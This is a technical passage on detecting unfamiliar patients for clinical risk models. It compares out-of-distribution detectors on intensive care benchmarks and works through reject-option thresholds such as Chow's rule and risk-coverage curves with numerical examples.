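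Isolation forests were first designed for continuous data. *Detecting Anomalous User Behavior Using an Extended Isolation Forest Algorithm* (2016) numbers the categories in an order that may be arbitrary and splits on those numbers, so the first and last categories are easier to isolate than those in the middle. *Isolation forests* (2021) avoids the ordering by sending one category down one branch and all the others down the other. *Random Similarity Isolation Forests* (2025) splits records by their similarity to one another, so it doesn't need to convert them to numbers.

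It is hard to say which of these works best on hospital codes. *From Zero to Hero* (2026), which presents a pretrained outlier detector for tables, notes that most public benchmarks are numerical and that the categorical features in the rest often have little to do with what makes a record anomalous. Its main test on categorical data had to use online payment fraud.

### Why the risk model's own confidence is a poor score

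The risk model's own lack of confidence is the easiest score to compute, but it can miss unfamiliar patients because confidence depends on how far a patient is from the model's decision boundary. The infant's 4% prediction in the first section looked confident even though the training data contained no similar patients.

A model with one standardised input and log-odds of −3 + 0.8x predicts a risk of 73% at x = 5, where the log-odds are 1, and 99.3% at x = 10, where they are 5. It makes the same predictions whether its training data contained thousands of patients at x = 10 or none above x = 4. If there were none, a score based on low confidence would rate the patient at x = 10 as more familiar than the one at x = 5, even though x = 10 is further from the training data.

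Neural networks have the same problem. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) proves this for networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Such a network divides the space of possible patients into a finite number of regions and is linear within each one. If one measurement keeps growing, the patient eventually enters a region that extends to infinity and stays there. From then on, the network behaves like the one-variable model above, and under mild conditions its predicted probability for one of the outcomes approaches 100%. The proof covers only continuous inputs, because a category cannot grow without limit.

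Calibration adjusts a model's probabilities to match observed outcomes in familiar patients, but it leaves the model's behaviour on very unfamiliar patients largely unchanged.

An ensemble adds an estimate of the variance described in the first section. The developers train several models with different random starting points or different samples of the data, and use the spread of their predictions as the score. As with the infant's heart rate, however, the members can all continue the same trend beyond the patients they were trained on. Suppose that the slopes in an ensemble range from 0.7 to 0.9:

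| | Lowest log-odds | Highest log-odds | Range of predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 62% to 82% |
| x = 10 | 4 | 6 | 98.2% to 99.8% |

As the patient moves away from the data, the members' disagreement in log-odds doubles, while their disagreement in predicted risk falls from 20 percentage points to less than 2. Ulmer and colleagues explain this geometrically in *Trust Issues*. Each member places its decision boundary slightly differently, so combining them widens the uncertain zone around the boundary but leaves large confident regions farther out, where there are no training patients.

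Ulmer and Cinà extend their proof to ensembles and show that four common measures of uncertainty each approach a fixed value as one input grows. That value can be high, for example when half the members approach a prediction of 0% and half approach 100%. Some methods therefore encourage members to disagree, such as the anchored ensemble, which pulls each member toward its own randomly drawn set of weights. In Ulmer and colleagues' experiments, this ensemble handled corrupted inputs better than an ordinary one but was slightly worse at predicting deaths (an AUROC of 0.837 instead of 0.847 on the Boston records).

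### Capturing Extreme Activations

*Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà, 2024) proposes a fix for networks that become more confident as patients become more unfamiliar. The last layer of a classifier computes weighted sums of the outputs, or activations, of the layer before it. The predicted probability can approach 100% only if some of these sums grow without limit, and because the weights are fixed, at least one activation must grow without limit too. An unusually large activation is therefore a warning sign even when the predicted probability looks reassuring.

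The method, Capturing Extreme Activations (CEA), measures how far the activations h(x) exceed a ceiling τ:

CEA(x) = ‖max(h(x) − τ, 0)‖

new score = old score + λ × CEA(x)

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squares. For tabular data, the developers set τ at 1.1 times the 99.9th percentile of the activations among familiar patients held out for validation. They set λ to the average old score among those patients divided by their average CEA, ignoring the sign.

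Suppose the ceiling τ is 5 and a familiar patient's activations are 2, 4.1 and 0.3. None is above the ceiling, so the score does not change. A patient with a corrupted input has activations of 2, 8 and 9. The excesses are 0, 3 and 4, so CEA is √(9 + 16) = 5. If the average old score is 0.10 and the average CEA is 0.02, then λ is 5 and the corrupted patient's score rises by 5 × 5 = 25. An old score of 0.01, which reflected 99% confidence, becomes 25.01.

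In a test on intensive care records with one input multiplied by 1,000, this raised the AUROC of a confidence-based detector from 0.13 to 0.94. It made no difference to a detector that already used Mahalanobis distance, which scored 0.94 with or without it. That detector applies the distance to the network's last hidden layer:

s(x) = min over outcomes k of (h(x) − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μₖ)

where μₖ is the average activation among training patients with outcome k. The 2024 paper argues against relying on distance alone, but its example of distance failing comes from an image classifier. For hospital records, CEA is most useful to a team that already has a confidence-based score and wants to keep it.

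CEA detects overconfidence, so it adds nothing for an unfamiliar patient like B whose activations stay within the usual range. It also requires access to a neural network's internal activations, which the vendor of a finished risk model may not provide. A logistic regression has no hidden layer, so its "activations" are just the inputs, and CEA becomes a check for unusually high input values.

### Choosing inputs, scales and training data

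Adding features can make a detector worse. Ulmer and colleagues started with 14 clinical variables and computed six statistics, such as the minimum and the mean, over seven time windows, which gave 588 features. With that many independent features, a typical squared Mahalanobis distance is 588 and the 99% cut-off is about 671. A patient who has one value 6 SDs from the mean but is otherwise average scores about 623 and is not flagged. With only two features, the same value would add 36 to the score, well above the cut-off of 9.21. Because the time windows overlap, the features also nearly duplicate one another. This makes the covariance matrix nearly singular, so tiny differences between duplicates can dominate the score.

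A sensible starting point is the risk model's inputs, with one or two summaries of each. Adding other fields makes the gate respond to differences that cannot directly affect the prediction, and the gate cannot detect errors in any model input it leaves out.

Without scaling, the variable with the largest numbers would dominate nearest-neighbour, autoencoder and one-class methods. Mahalanobis distance gives the same answer in any units. Even after scaling, a variable's skew affects how much it contributes to a distance. In van de Velden and colleagues' simulations, two values from a normal distribution differed by 1.13 SDs on average and two from a strongly skewed one by 0.77, so the skewed variable counted for less. Dividing by the interquartile range instead gave average differences of 0.84 and 1.49, so the skewed variable counted for more. Taking the logarithm of a variable with a long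 upper tail, such as lactate, before scaling it reduces the problem.

The means and SDs should come from the training data and stay fixed. If a new hospital standardises with its own means and SDs, a laboratory that reports every lactate nine times too high produces the same standardised values as one that reports them correctly, so the gate cannot detect the error.

If only 3% of the training patients died, the detector may also treat patients who are about to die as unfamiliar, and these are the patients for whom the prediction matters most. Building a separate density model for each outcome doesn't help, because a new patient's outcome is unknown at the time of prediction. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* recommends monitoring the rarer group's scores when comparing detectors. It also recommends checking which inputs contribute most to a high score. This is easy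 with an autoencoder because each variable has its own reconstruction error. For patient B, the two pressures contribute equally, which correctly points to the pair.

Finally, the detector should be trained on development data that the risk model did not use, such as the internal test set, as Azizmalayeri and colleagues advise in their 2026 paper. A risk model tends to be more accurate on its training patients than on new ones, and a detector tends to give its training patients unfamiliarity scores that are too low. In the extreme case, a nearest-neighbour search finds the patient's own record at a distance of zero. If both are trained on the same patients, low scores and accurate predictions will coincide for reasons that do not carry over to new patients, and the gate will look better than it is.

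With 10,000 patients, a team might use 6,000 to train the risk model, 2,000 to train the detector and 2,000 to set the threshold. Rare groups may be missing from the detector's smaller share, so the detector may flag patients from groups that the risk model did train on. A hospital without access to the development data can train the detector on its own patients, but the score then measures how unusual a patient is for that hospital. If the hospital's patients differ from those used to develop the risk model, the gate will still pass most of them.

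## Testing whether the detector finds unfamiliar patients

Hospital records have no out-of-distribution label, so developers testing a detector have to choose stand-ins for unfamiliar patients. They can hold a clinically defined group out of the training data, use records from another hospital or a later period, or corrupt single values in ordinary records. The result depends largely on this choice. In one benchmark, an autoencoder detected patients from another database almost perfectly, but when researchers trained it on patients over 70, it failed to detect younger patients as unfamiliar.

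### Choosing the stand-ins

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* recommends testing the detector on patients who fall outside fixed criteria such as an age limit, patients who temporarily fall outside the criteria, such as those still on a ventilator, and patients with a disease that is rare or missing in the training data. If the developers of the risk model excluded enough such patients, the team can train the detector once and score the excluded patients. Otherwise, the team has to remove each group from the training data in turn and train a new detector for each one.

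These groups consist of real patients, and a clinician can explain why each one matters. But removing a large group also changes what the detector learns. The 2020 studies below use a selection of Boston records with 21,139 stays, of which 18,299 began with an emergency or urgent admission. A detector trained on only the other 2,840 stays is very different from the one a hospital would install. The test also covers only groups that somebody thought of, and a fixed rule could often exclude those without a detector.

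Testing a detector on records from another hospital exposes it to differences that nobody listed in advance. Some of these have little to do with patients, so a detector can pass the test by reacting to how often nurses chart blood pressure. Records from a later period at the same hospital are closer to the data a gate will receive in use. But new patients, equipment and record-keeping habits tend to arrive together, so a rise in the detector's scores doesn't show which of them caused it.

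A team that corrupts values itself knows exactly which records it altered and can vary the size of the error. The usual method is to multiply one randomly chosen feature by 10, 100 or 1,000. But in the studies below, researchers turned each vital sign or laboratory value into 42 summary features, and the test alters only one of them. A real unit error would change the mean, minimum and maximum in every time window together, and the previous section showed that an autoencoder can miss values that move together in a familiar direction. Multiplying a zero also has no effect, so some "corrupted" records may be unchanged.

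A random split draws the familiar test patients from the same hospitals as the training patients, which makes them easier to recognise than the familiar patients a gate will meet elsewhere. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, measured this effect on general tables, where the detector had to find rows from a category missing from the training data. On six tasks, they replaced the familiar-category rows with ones from new sources, such as a new user or region. The AUROC of all eight detectors fell by 5 to 16 points, and their ranking changed. If a gate will be used at a hospital that supplied no training data, its familiar test patients should come from a hospital left out of training. Otherwise the test will probably understate the false rejection rate.

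### Two measures of detection

A detector's AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar patient gets a higher OOD score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Suppose three unfamiliar patients score 9, 6 and 3, and four familiar patients score 5, 4, 2 and 1. The unfamiliar patient has the higher score in 10 of the 12 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A value below 0.5 means unfamiliar patients tend to get lower OOD scores than familiar ones.

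AUROC summarises performance across all possible thresholds, but a working gate has only one. The second measure is the share of familiar patients the gate rejects when its threshold is set to catch a fixed share of unfamiliar patients, usually 95%. Papers often call this false rejection rate at 95% detection FPR@95. In the small example, catching all three unfamiliar patients requires a threshold of 3, which also rejects two of the four familiar patients, or 50%.

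A detector with a respectable AUROC can still have a very high false rejection rate. The table assumes that both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread.

| Gap between the average scores | AUROC | False rejection rate at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 95% |
| 1 SD | 0.76 | 74% |
| 2 SD | 0.92 | 36% |
| 3 SD | 0.98 | 9% |

### Uncertainty estimates on intensive care records

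In 2020, two overlapping teams tested whether a mortality model's own uncertainty could serve as the OOD score. Meijerink, Cinà and Tonutti (2020), in *Uncertainty estimation for classification and risk prediction on medical tabular data*, used the 21,139 Boston stays to predict in-hospital death from the first 48 hours of data. They compared a VAE with three uncertainty estimates: an ensemble of five neural networks, five logistic regressions fitted to resampled data, and Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network many times with random units switched off. The held-out groups included each sex, four ethnic groups, elective and emergency admissions, and patients with one of five diagnoses.

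The VAE's AUROC was above 0.5 for every group, though sometimes only slightly. The uncertainty scores stayed close to 0.5 for most groups. They did best on emergency admissions, but they made elective admissions look more familiar than the ordinary test patients. Predicted risk probably explains much of this. Only 3.4% of the elective patients died, against 14.8% of the emergency patients, and a low predicted risk looks confident even when the patient is unfamiliar, as with the infant in the first section. For new diagnoses, the VAE was no better than the other methods. When the researchers rescaled 30 randomly chosen features one at a time, only the VAE detected the corruption reliably, and the ensembles became more certain on average.

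Ulmer and colleagues extended the tests to more uncertainty methods and to eICU, the multi-hospital US database, from which they took 38,072 stays. They also compared the two databases with each other, and used an autoencoder and probabilistic principal component analysis (PPCA, a linear density model) as separate detectors. For each held-out group in the Boston data, they reported the share of the 588 features whose averages differed significantly from those of the remaining patients:

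| Held-out group | Features that differed | Did the methods detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Newborns | 70% | Yes |
| Elective admissions | 64% | No |
| Kidney failure | 57% | No |
| Women | 31% | No |

The autoencoder and PPCA also failed, though not as badly as the uncertainty scores. Meijerink and colleagues had reported better results for a VAE on the same Boston stays, but the findings conflict less than they seem to, because an AUROC slightly above 0.5 is evidence of a difference but is too low for a useful gate.

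When one database represented familiar patients and the other unfamiliar ones, the autoencoder and PPCA did best in both directions. Two of the uncertainty methods, a Bayesian network and the anchored ensemble, did well when trained on the Boston data but not when trained on eICU, so a team that tested only one direction would have misjudged both methods.

### Separate detectors on Amsterdam records

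*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* compared six separate detectors, rather than uncertainty scores, on 15,753 intensive care patients at Amsterdam University Medical Centers. The risk model predicts death or readmission within seven days of leaving intensive care, for patients whose doctors are already considering discharge. The first test therefore treated records from each patient's last day in the unit as familiar and records from earlier days as unfamiliar. Five of the six detectors correctly gave higher scores to patients further from discharge. A normalizing flow almost perfectly distinguished last-day records from those taken four or five days before discharge.

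The flow also reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98 for patients receiving drugs that support the heart or blood pressure. It scored above 0.90 for 130 patients with confirmed COVID-19 and 140 suspected cases. The autoencoder, the VAE and PPCA scored above 0.70 for the confirmed cases. These results are much better than those in the 2020 studies, and the guidelines present the tests as near OOD.

They may be easier to detect than that label suggests. Patients on blood pressure drugs are often critically ill, and their vital signs and laboratory results tend to show it. The flow also separated patients on ventilators well. No input directly recorded ventilator use, but the inputs did include tidal volume, the size of each breath, which ventilators measure. The COVID-19 records came from the same unit but through a separate national collection set up for the pandemic, so the detectors may have responded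 partly to a later period or different data processing. Some groups were also too small for a reliable AUROC, such as the two groups of patients who died in intensive care, which had four and six people.

The guidelines include a check on which features a detector responds to. The team splits the patients on one feature, such as heart rate, trains the detector on one group and scores the other. It then uses an attribution method (SHAP, which divides a score among the inputs) to see whether that feature accounts for the high scores. Clinicians can also review the highest-scoring ordinary patients and judge whether the reasons for their scores make sense. Explaining a score took about 1.8 seconds per patient for the autoencoder and PPCA, and between 24 and 68 seconds for the other four detectors, which matters if the explanation has to appear with the rejection.

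### The eICU and MIMIC-IV benchmark

*Unmasking the Chameleons*, a 2023 benchmark by Azizmalayeri and colleagues, is the broadest comparison on health records. It uses 54,826 patients from eICU and 18,180 from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston records. The researchers tested seven density-based detectors and 17 that work from a trained mortality model. They ran each of the 17 with three kinds of mortality model: a plain neural network, a ResNet (which adds shortcuts between layers) and a transformer.

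For far OOD, each database served as the unfamiliar data for the other. For near OOD, the researchers split a database by age, sex, ethnicity, admission type or first intensive care unit. They also multiplied single features by 10, 100 and 1,000. Each cell below shows the AUROC, with the false rejection rate at 95% detection in brackets. The last two columns use the ResNet.

| Familiar → unfamiliar | Autoencoder | Flow | Mahalanobis distance | Low confidence |
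|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU → MIMIC-IV | 0.97 (18%) | 1.00 (0%) | 0.97 (14%) | 0.64 (89%) |
| MIMIC-IV → eICU | 1.00 (0.2%) | 0.87 (36%) | 1.00 (0.4%) | 0.20 (97%) |
| MIMIC-IV: cardiac unit → other units | 0.79 (73%) | 0.32 (97%) | 0.74 (77%) | 0.65 (90%) |
| eICU: white → other ethnicities | 0.55 (93%) | 0.61 (90%) | 0.58 (91%) | 0.51 (95%) |
| eICU: over 70 → 70 or under | 0.50 (94%) | 0.50 (95%) | 0.52 (94%) | 0.47 (96%) |
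| eICU → one feature × 10 | 0.81 (47%) | 0.70 (60%) | 0.74 (58%) | 0.49 (91%) |
| eICU → one feature × 1,000 | 0.90 (22%) | 0.88 (27%) | 0.91 (21%) | 0.17 (98%) |

With MIMIC-IV as the familiar data, the autoencoder detects 95% of eICU patients while wrongly rejecting 2 in 1,000 familiar ones. To detect 95% of patients from other units in the same hospital, it wrongly rejects 727 in 1,000 familiar ones. The unfamiliar patients a hospital sees will mostly be like this second group. Someone on a new drug or admitted to an unusual ward is recorded in the same system as everyone else and shares most of their values. MIMIC-IV and eICU differ far more than that. When Ulmer and colleagues plotted eICU against the older Boston records, the two hardly overlapped, so the far-OOD test mainly shows that a detector can tell two databases apart.

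The flow did very well in Amsterdam but was worse than chance on the cardiac unit test. It was given 56 features in the Amsterdam study and several hundred in the benchmark, which may partly explain the difference. A detector's ranking on one hospital's records is therefore weak evidence about its ranking on another's. The risk model's accuracy is also a poor guide to how well a detector will work with it. The transformer predicted mortality best in both databases, but Mahalanobis distance detected far-OOD patients better with the ResNet.

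The researchers removed every patient with a missing value in the features they used, so the benchmark does not test detectors on incomplete records, which are among the most common unfamiliar cases a gate will receive in clinical use.

All these results predate 2025, but the benchmark remains in use. *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (2025) evaluated a new detector on the benchmark's eICU tests. Azizmalayeri's doctoral thesis, *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI* (2026), includes the benchmark and repeats its conclusion that current methods find obvious cases but struggle with subtle shifts. Confidence scores can still be weak detectors in newer prediction models. Wu and colleagues tested TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables. Its confidence gave an AUROC below 0.24 on four of their general tables, and a nearest-neighbour distance scored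 0.84 to 0.87 on three of those four.

### Clinically different but statistically ordinary

Elective patients differ from emergency patients in clinically obvious ways. In eICU, 81% of features had significantly different averages in elective admissions than in the rest. But when Ulmer and colleagues plotted the data, the elective patients were scattered among the others.

Statistical significance depends on the number of patients, whereas a gate classifies one patient at a time. If a variable's mean differs by 0.1 SD between the 2,840 elective and 18,299 emergency stays in Boston, the difference is about five standard errors from zero and clearly statistically significant. But the two distributions overlap almost completely, and a score based on this variable alone would have an AUROC of 0.53.

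Many small differences can be hard to detect without examples of the new group. Suppose that 588 independent features each differ by 0.1 SD between the familiar and new groups. A classifier trained on both groups could combine these differences and reach an AUROC of 0.96. Mahalanobis distance, fitted to the familiar group alone, reaches only 0.55 because it weights deviations in all directions equally. The average squared distance rises from 588 in the familiar group to 594 in the new one, while individual patients vary around that average with an SD of about 34.

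A held-out group can also look more familiar than the patients in the training data. If its averages are similar but its members vary less, most of them lie near the centre of the training data and get low scores, which can push the AUROC well below 0.5.

Labelling a whole group as unfamiliar creates a further problem. Suppose one in ten of its members is unlike the training patients and the other nine are ordinary. A perfect detector would give that one patient the highest score and rank the rest at random, for an AUROC of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Its false rejection rate at 95% detection would be 94%, because it would have to flag nearly all the ordinary members to reach 95% of the group. The autoencoder's figures for ethnicity in the benchmark are almost the same (0.55 and 93%), so these two measures can't distinguish a detector that finds the few unusual patients from one that finds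 almost nobody. Examining the group's highest-scoring members would help to distinguish them.

Nor is a score near 0.5 always a fault, as the *BEDS-Bench* results for men and women showed.

### A detector can fail when the prediction task changes

All the risk models above predict a yes/no outcome, such as whether a patient will die in hospital, but many clinical models predict how long a patient will remain alive or free of disease. *CURE-OOD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest test of detectors on such a model. It used CT scans of 2,366 patients with head and neck cancer to predict four outcomes: overall survival and survival without local, regional or distant recurrence. The study split the scans by four scanner settings, such as slice thickness and exposure time, and trained a separate model for each of the 16 combinations of outcome and setting. Each test compared 100 scans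 with familiar settings and 100 with unfamiliar ones.

Nine detectors designed for classification did poorly. For overall survival, the average AUROC over the four settings was 0.50 for low confidence and 0.41 for the energy score, which a classifier's developers compute from its raw outputs zₖ:

s(x) = −log Σ exp(zₖ)

In a classifier, a familiar case usually produces a large output for one class, which gives a low energy score. The survival model has an output for each period of follow-up, and a strongly negative output means the patient will probably survive that period. Suppose a familiar low-risk patient has eight outputs of −4, and a patient with an unfamiliar scan has eight outputs of −1. Their energy scores are 1.9 and −1.1, so the familiar patient has the higher score and wrongly appears less familiar. Zhao and colleagues observed this reversal in their data, where scans with unfamiliar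 settings produced outputs closer to zero.

They propose a different score, HazardDev, which sums the differences between a patient's predicted hazard in each period (the risk of the event in that period, given survival until then) and the training average. It had the best average AUROC for each outcome, from 0.56 to 0.59. But negative differences cancel positive ones, and the training average is the same for everyone, so HazardDev ranks patients by their total predicted hazard. A gate using it would reject the sickest familiar patients first and pass an unfamiliar patient with a low predicted risk.

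With 100 scans in each group, chance alone can move an AUROC by about 0.08 in either direction, so many individual results are indistinguishable from 0.5. The energy score's AUROC of 0.38 for exposure time is far enough below 0.5 to count as a real reversal. How well HazardDev detected a shift was also only weakly correlated (0.26) with how much that shift harmed the predictions.

All nine detectors use the survival model's outputs or the layers that produce them. A separate gate on the inputs would avoid the reversal, but the study did not include one. A team that takes its OOD score from the risk model should repeat the detection test whenever it changes what the model predicts, even if the patients and their records stay the same.

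## Choosing the threshold: coverage against safety

A detector only ranks patients by how unfamiliar they look. Someone still has to choose the score above which the gate withholds a prediction, and that choice depends on how harmful a wrong prediction is compared with no prediction. Chow worked out the basic comparison for ambiguous printed characters, and it also applies to unfamiliar patients.

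### Chow's rule

Suppose the sepsis model has to choose between an alert and no alert for a patient whose probability of sepsis is p. Each wrong decision costs 1 and each withheld decision costs c. An alert is wrong with probability 1 − p and no alert is wrong with probability p, so the better choice has an expected cost equal to the smaller of the two. Chow's rule is to withhold when that cost exceeds the cost of withholding:

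min(p, 1 − p) > c

If c is 0.2, the system withholds for probabilities between 20% and 80%. If c is 0.5 or more, it never withholds, because even a coin toss would have no greater expected loss than withholding. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule doesn't need exact probabilities. Once p is known to be above 80%, the decision is the same at 88% as at 96%, so calibration matters most near the cut-offs.

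In medicine, a missed case usually costs more than a false alarm. Let a missed case cost M, a false alarm F and a withheld prediction W. The expected costs are then (1 − p)F for an alert, pM for no alert and W for withholding, and the system should withhold when

W/M < p < 1 − W/F

*What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) derives the same pair of thresholds for general costs. Without a reject option, an alert is worthwhile when p exceeds F/(M + F). The sepsis model's alert threshold of 15% fits a cost of M = 17 for a missed case and F = 3 for a false alarm. If withholding a prediction costs 1, the system withholds when p is between 5.9% and 66.7%, which includes both of the 70-year-olds in the first section, at 17% and 50%. If withholding costs 2, the range shrinks to between 11.8% and 33.3%, and the patient at 50% gets an alert. If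 withholding costs 2.55 or more, the system never withholds.

Under either cost, the infant at 4% still gets "no alert", because Chow's rule takes p as correct.

Few hospitals can measure a missed sepsis case and ten minutes of a doctor's time on the same scale. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that they don't have to. A team can fix the cost of withholding, the highest acceptable selective risk or the lowest acceptable coverage. In all three cases, the best rule is to withhold a prediction when the patient's expected loss is above a cut-off. *MOBA* (2019) describes an intermediate option that needs the costs of the two types of error and a cap on the share of withheld predictions, but no cost for withholding. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) sets separate caps for patients with and without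 the outcome, which stops a system from achieving a low error rate by withholding predictions for most of the people who become ill.

### Risk-coverage curves

Before choosing a threshold, the team can compare the options on a risk-coverage curve. To draw it, they sort test patients by score, move the threshold from one end to the other, and plot selective risk against coverage. Random rejection gives a flat curve on average, whereas a useful gate lowers selective risk as coverage falls. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) recommend a closely related plot, the error-reject curve, to help set an acceptable error or reject rate in *Classification with Reject Option*.

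The vertical axis can show any loss. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) notes that accuracy is often a poor measure when one outcome is much rarer than the other. If 4% of patients develop sepsis, a model that never raises an alert is 96% accurate.

Researchers often reduce the risk-coverage curve to the area under it, where lower is better. Franc and colleagues explain that this area is the expected selective risk if someone picked the target coverage at random between 0% and 100%. It therefore gives performance near 10% coverage as much weight as performance near 90%, even though a hospital is unlikely to run a sepsis model at 10% coverage.

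Suppose two gates each rank the same ten patients from most to least familiar, and the risk model is wrong about two of them.

| | Gate A | Gate B |
|---|---|---|
| Places of the two errors in the ranking | 2nd and 10th | 6th and 7th |
| Error rate at 90% coverage | 1 in 9 (11%) | 2 in 9 (22%) |
| Area under the risk-coverage curve | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Area with all ten patients as the denominator | 0.10 | 0.09 |

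The usual area strongly favours gate B, although a hospital that rejects one patient in ten would be safer with gate A. Nearly all of A's area comes from the error ranked second by confidence, which makes up half of the predictions at 20% coverage and a third at 30%. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) identifies this overweighting of high-confidence errors as the measure's main fault. It proposes dividing the released errors by all patients instead of only those who received a prediction, which gives the last row of the table. In the paper's tests of 13 confidence scores, this changed the ranking on five of six datasets.

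The new area still averages over every coverage, so B again scores slightly better. Both areas also depend on the risk model as well as the gate, because a more accurate model lowers them even if the gate stays the same. The useful number for a hospital is the selective risk at the coverage it intends to use.

### A gate for 10,000 patients

Suppose 500 of 10,000 patients are OOD. The risk model is wrong for 10% of in-distribution patients and 30% of OOD patients. The team sets the gate to reject 5% of in-distribution patients. The table gives expected numbers, so some counts include half a patient.

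| | No gate | Gate catches 60% of OOD patients | Gate catches 30% of OOD patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution patients rejected | 0 | 475 | 475 |
| OOD patients rejected | 0 | 300 | 150 |
| Coverage | 100% | 92.25% | 93.75% |
| Wrong predictions released | 1,100 | 962.5 | 1,007.5 |
| Error rate among released predictions | 11.0% | 10.4% | 10.7% |
| Rejected patients whose prediction was correct | – | 637.5 of 775 (82%) | 532.5 of 625 (85%) |

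The better gate makes the released predictions only slightly safer, and most of the predictions it withholds are correct. Even if a perfect gate rejected all 500 OOD patients and nobody else, 10% of the released predictions would still be wrong, because 950 of the 1,100 errors are for in-distribution patients.

If scores are normally distributed, as in the previous section's table, catching 60% of OOD patients at a 5% false rejection rate corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.91. Catching 30% corresponds to about 0.79, the autoencoder's AUROC in the 2023 benchmark on patients from other units of the Boston hospital. The right-hand column is therefore more realistic for near-OOD patients.

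The better gate withholds 775 predictions to avoid 137.5 errors, or 5.6 for each error, so it is worth using only if releasing a wrong prediction is more than 5.6 times as bad as withholding a prediction. One of the measures that Hendrickx and colleagues describe, combined quality, is the share of patients whose prediction was either correct and released or wrong and withheld. The gate lowers combined quality from 89% to 84%, because withholding a correct prediction reduces the score as much as releasing a wrong one.

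An average over all 775 patients doesn't show where to put the threshold, though. For that, the team needs the error rate among the extra patients whom the gate rejects each time the threshold moves. With the better gate and normally distributed scores, the figures are:

| False rejection rate | OOD patients caught | Coverage | Error rate among released predictions | Error rate among the patients added by this step |
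|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33% | 97.4% | 10.7% | 23% |
| 5% | 60% | 92.25% | 10.4% | 15% |
| 10% | 73% | 86.8% | 10.3% | 12% |
| 20% | 85% | 76.7% | 10.2% | 11% |

The last column shows Chow's rule applied to groups of patients. If withholding a prediction is one seventh as harmful as making a wrong one, the gate should reject groups with an error rate above 14%, which puts the false rejection rate near 5%. If it is one fifth as harmful, the cutoff rises to 20% and the gate should reject far fewer patients. Beyond a false rejection rate of 10%, the additional patients rejected differ little from the average patient.

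A team without outcome data for OOD patients cannot fill in that column, but it can still fix the false rejection rate. For a rate of 5%, as in the sepsis model COMPOSER, the team scores familiar patients whose data were not used to build the risk model or the detector, then sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of their scores. The true rate will usually be between 4% and 6% with 2,000 such patients, but could easily be between 2% and 8% with 200.

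### When unfamiliar patients are rare

If only 50 of the 10,000 patients are OOD, the same gate, with a 5% false rejection rate and 60% detection, rejects about 498 familiar patients and 30 OOD patients. Only one in 18 rejected patients is OOD, compared with about two in five before. The error rate falls from 10.10% to 10.04%, and the gate withholds nine predictions for every error it avoids, which is barely better than rejecting patients at random. Staff may also stop paying attention to rejections when so few involve OOD patients.

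The rarer OOD patients are, the lower the false rejection rate has to be. A gate tuned on a test set that is half OOD will reject far too many people on a ward where few patients are OOD. A gate can still be justified for a rare group if errors in that group are frequent or dangerous enough, but the benefit will barely change the average error rate over all patients, so the team should report results for OOD patients separately.

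### Rejected patients who later have the event

Selective risk excludes rejected patients, so a system can look safer while finding fewer sick people. Suppose 400 of the 10,000 patients develop sepsis and the model without a gate alerts for 320 of them, a sensitivity of 80%. The gate rejects 60 of the 400, including 30 who would have triggered an alert.

Of the 340 patients who develop sepsis and still receive a prediction, the model now alerts for 290, or 85%. Those 290 are 72.5% of the 400 patients who develop sepsis. The ward gets 30 fewer correct alerts than before, even though the 85% looks like an improvement.

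A rejected patient who later has the event should stay in the denominator. Whether that patient counts as found depends on what staff did after the rejection. If nobody acted, the patient is a missed case. If every rejection led to a prompt examination and doctors recognised 45 of the 60 in time, the whole system found 335 of 400, or 84%. Researchers who haven't observed what staff do should report the 72.5% as well as the 85%.

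### Rules that combine novelty and ambiguity

A gate rejects only for novelty and Chow's rule only for ambiguity. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best way to do both when the costs and distributions are known. Let q be the probability that a patient with inputs x is OOD, and r(x) the expected loss from predicting if the patient is in-distribution. Predicting for an OOD patient costs b. Withholding costs a for an in-distribution patient and d for an OOD one. The system should withhold when predicting has the higher expected cost:

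(1 − q) r(x) + q b > (1 − q) a + q d

Bayes' rule converts q into two quantities: π, the share of all patients who are OOD, and g(x), the density of OOD patients at x divided by the density of in-distribution patients there. The condition becomes

r(x) + (b − d) × π/(1 − π) × g(x) > a

The first term measures ambiguity and the second measures novelty. A patient can qualify for rejection with a high value on either term or moderate values on both.

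In the 10,000-patient example, suppose an error costs 1, so that b is 0.30, and withholding a prediction costs 0.15 for any patient. If 5% of patients are OOD, the system should reject a patient with an expected error of 10% when g(x) exceeds 6.3. The threshold is 16.5 for a patient with an expected error of 2%, and 1.3 for one at 14%, whose expected error is already close to the cost of withholding. If only 0.5% of patients are OOD, the threshold for the first patient rises from 6.3 to 66.

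*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule of the same form from a limit on the total share of cases rejected. The rule reduces to Chow's rule when novelty has no weight, and to rejection by density ratio when ambiguity has no weight. The paper also gives an example in which confidence alone fails badly. All the outcomes in the training data are equally likely for every patient, so the model's confidence is always the same, however likely a patient is to belong to a category absent from that data.

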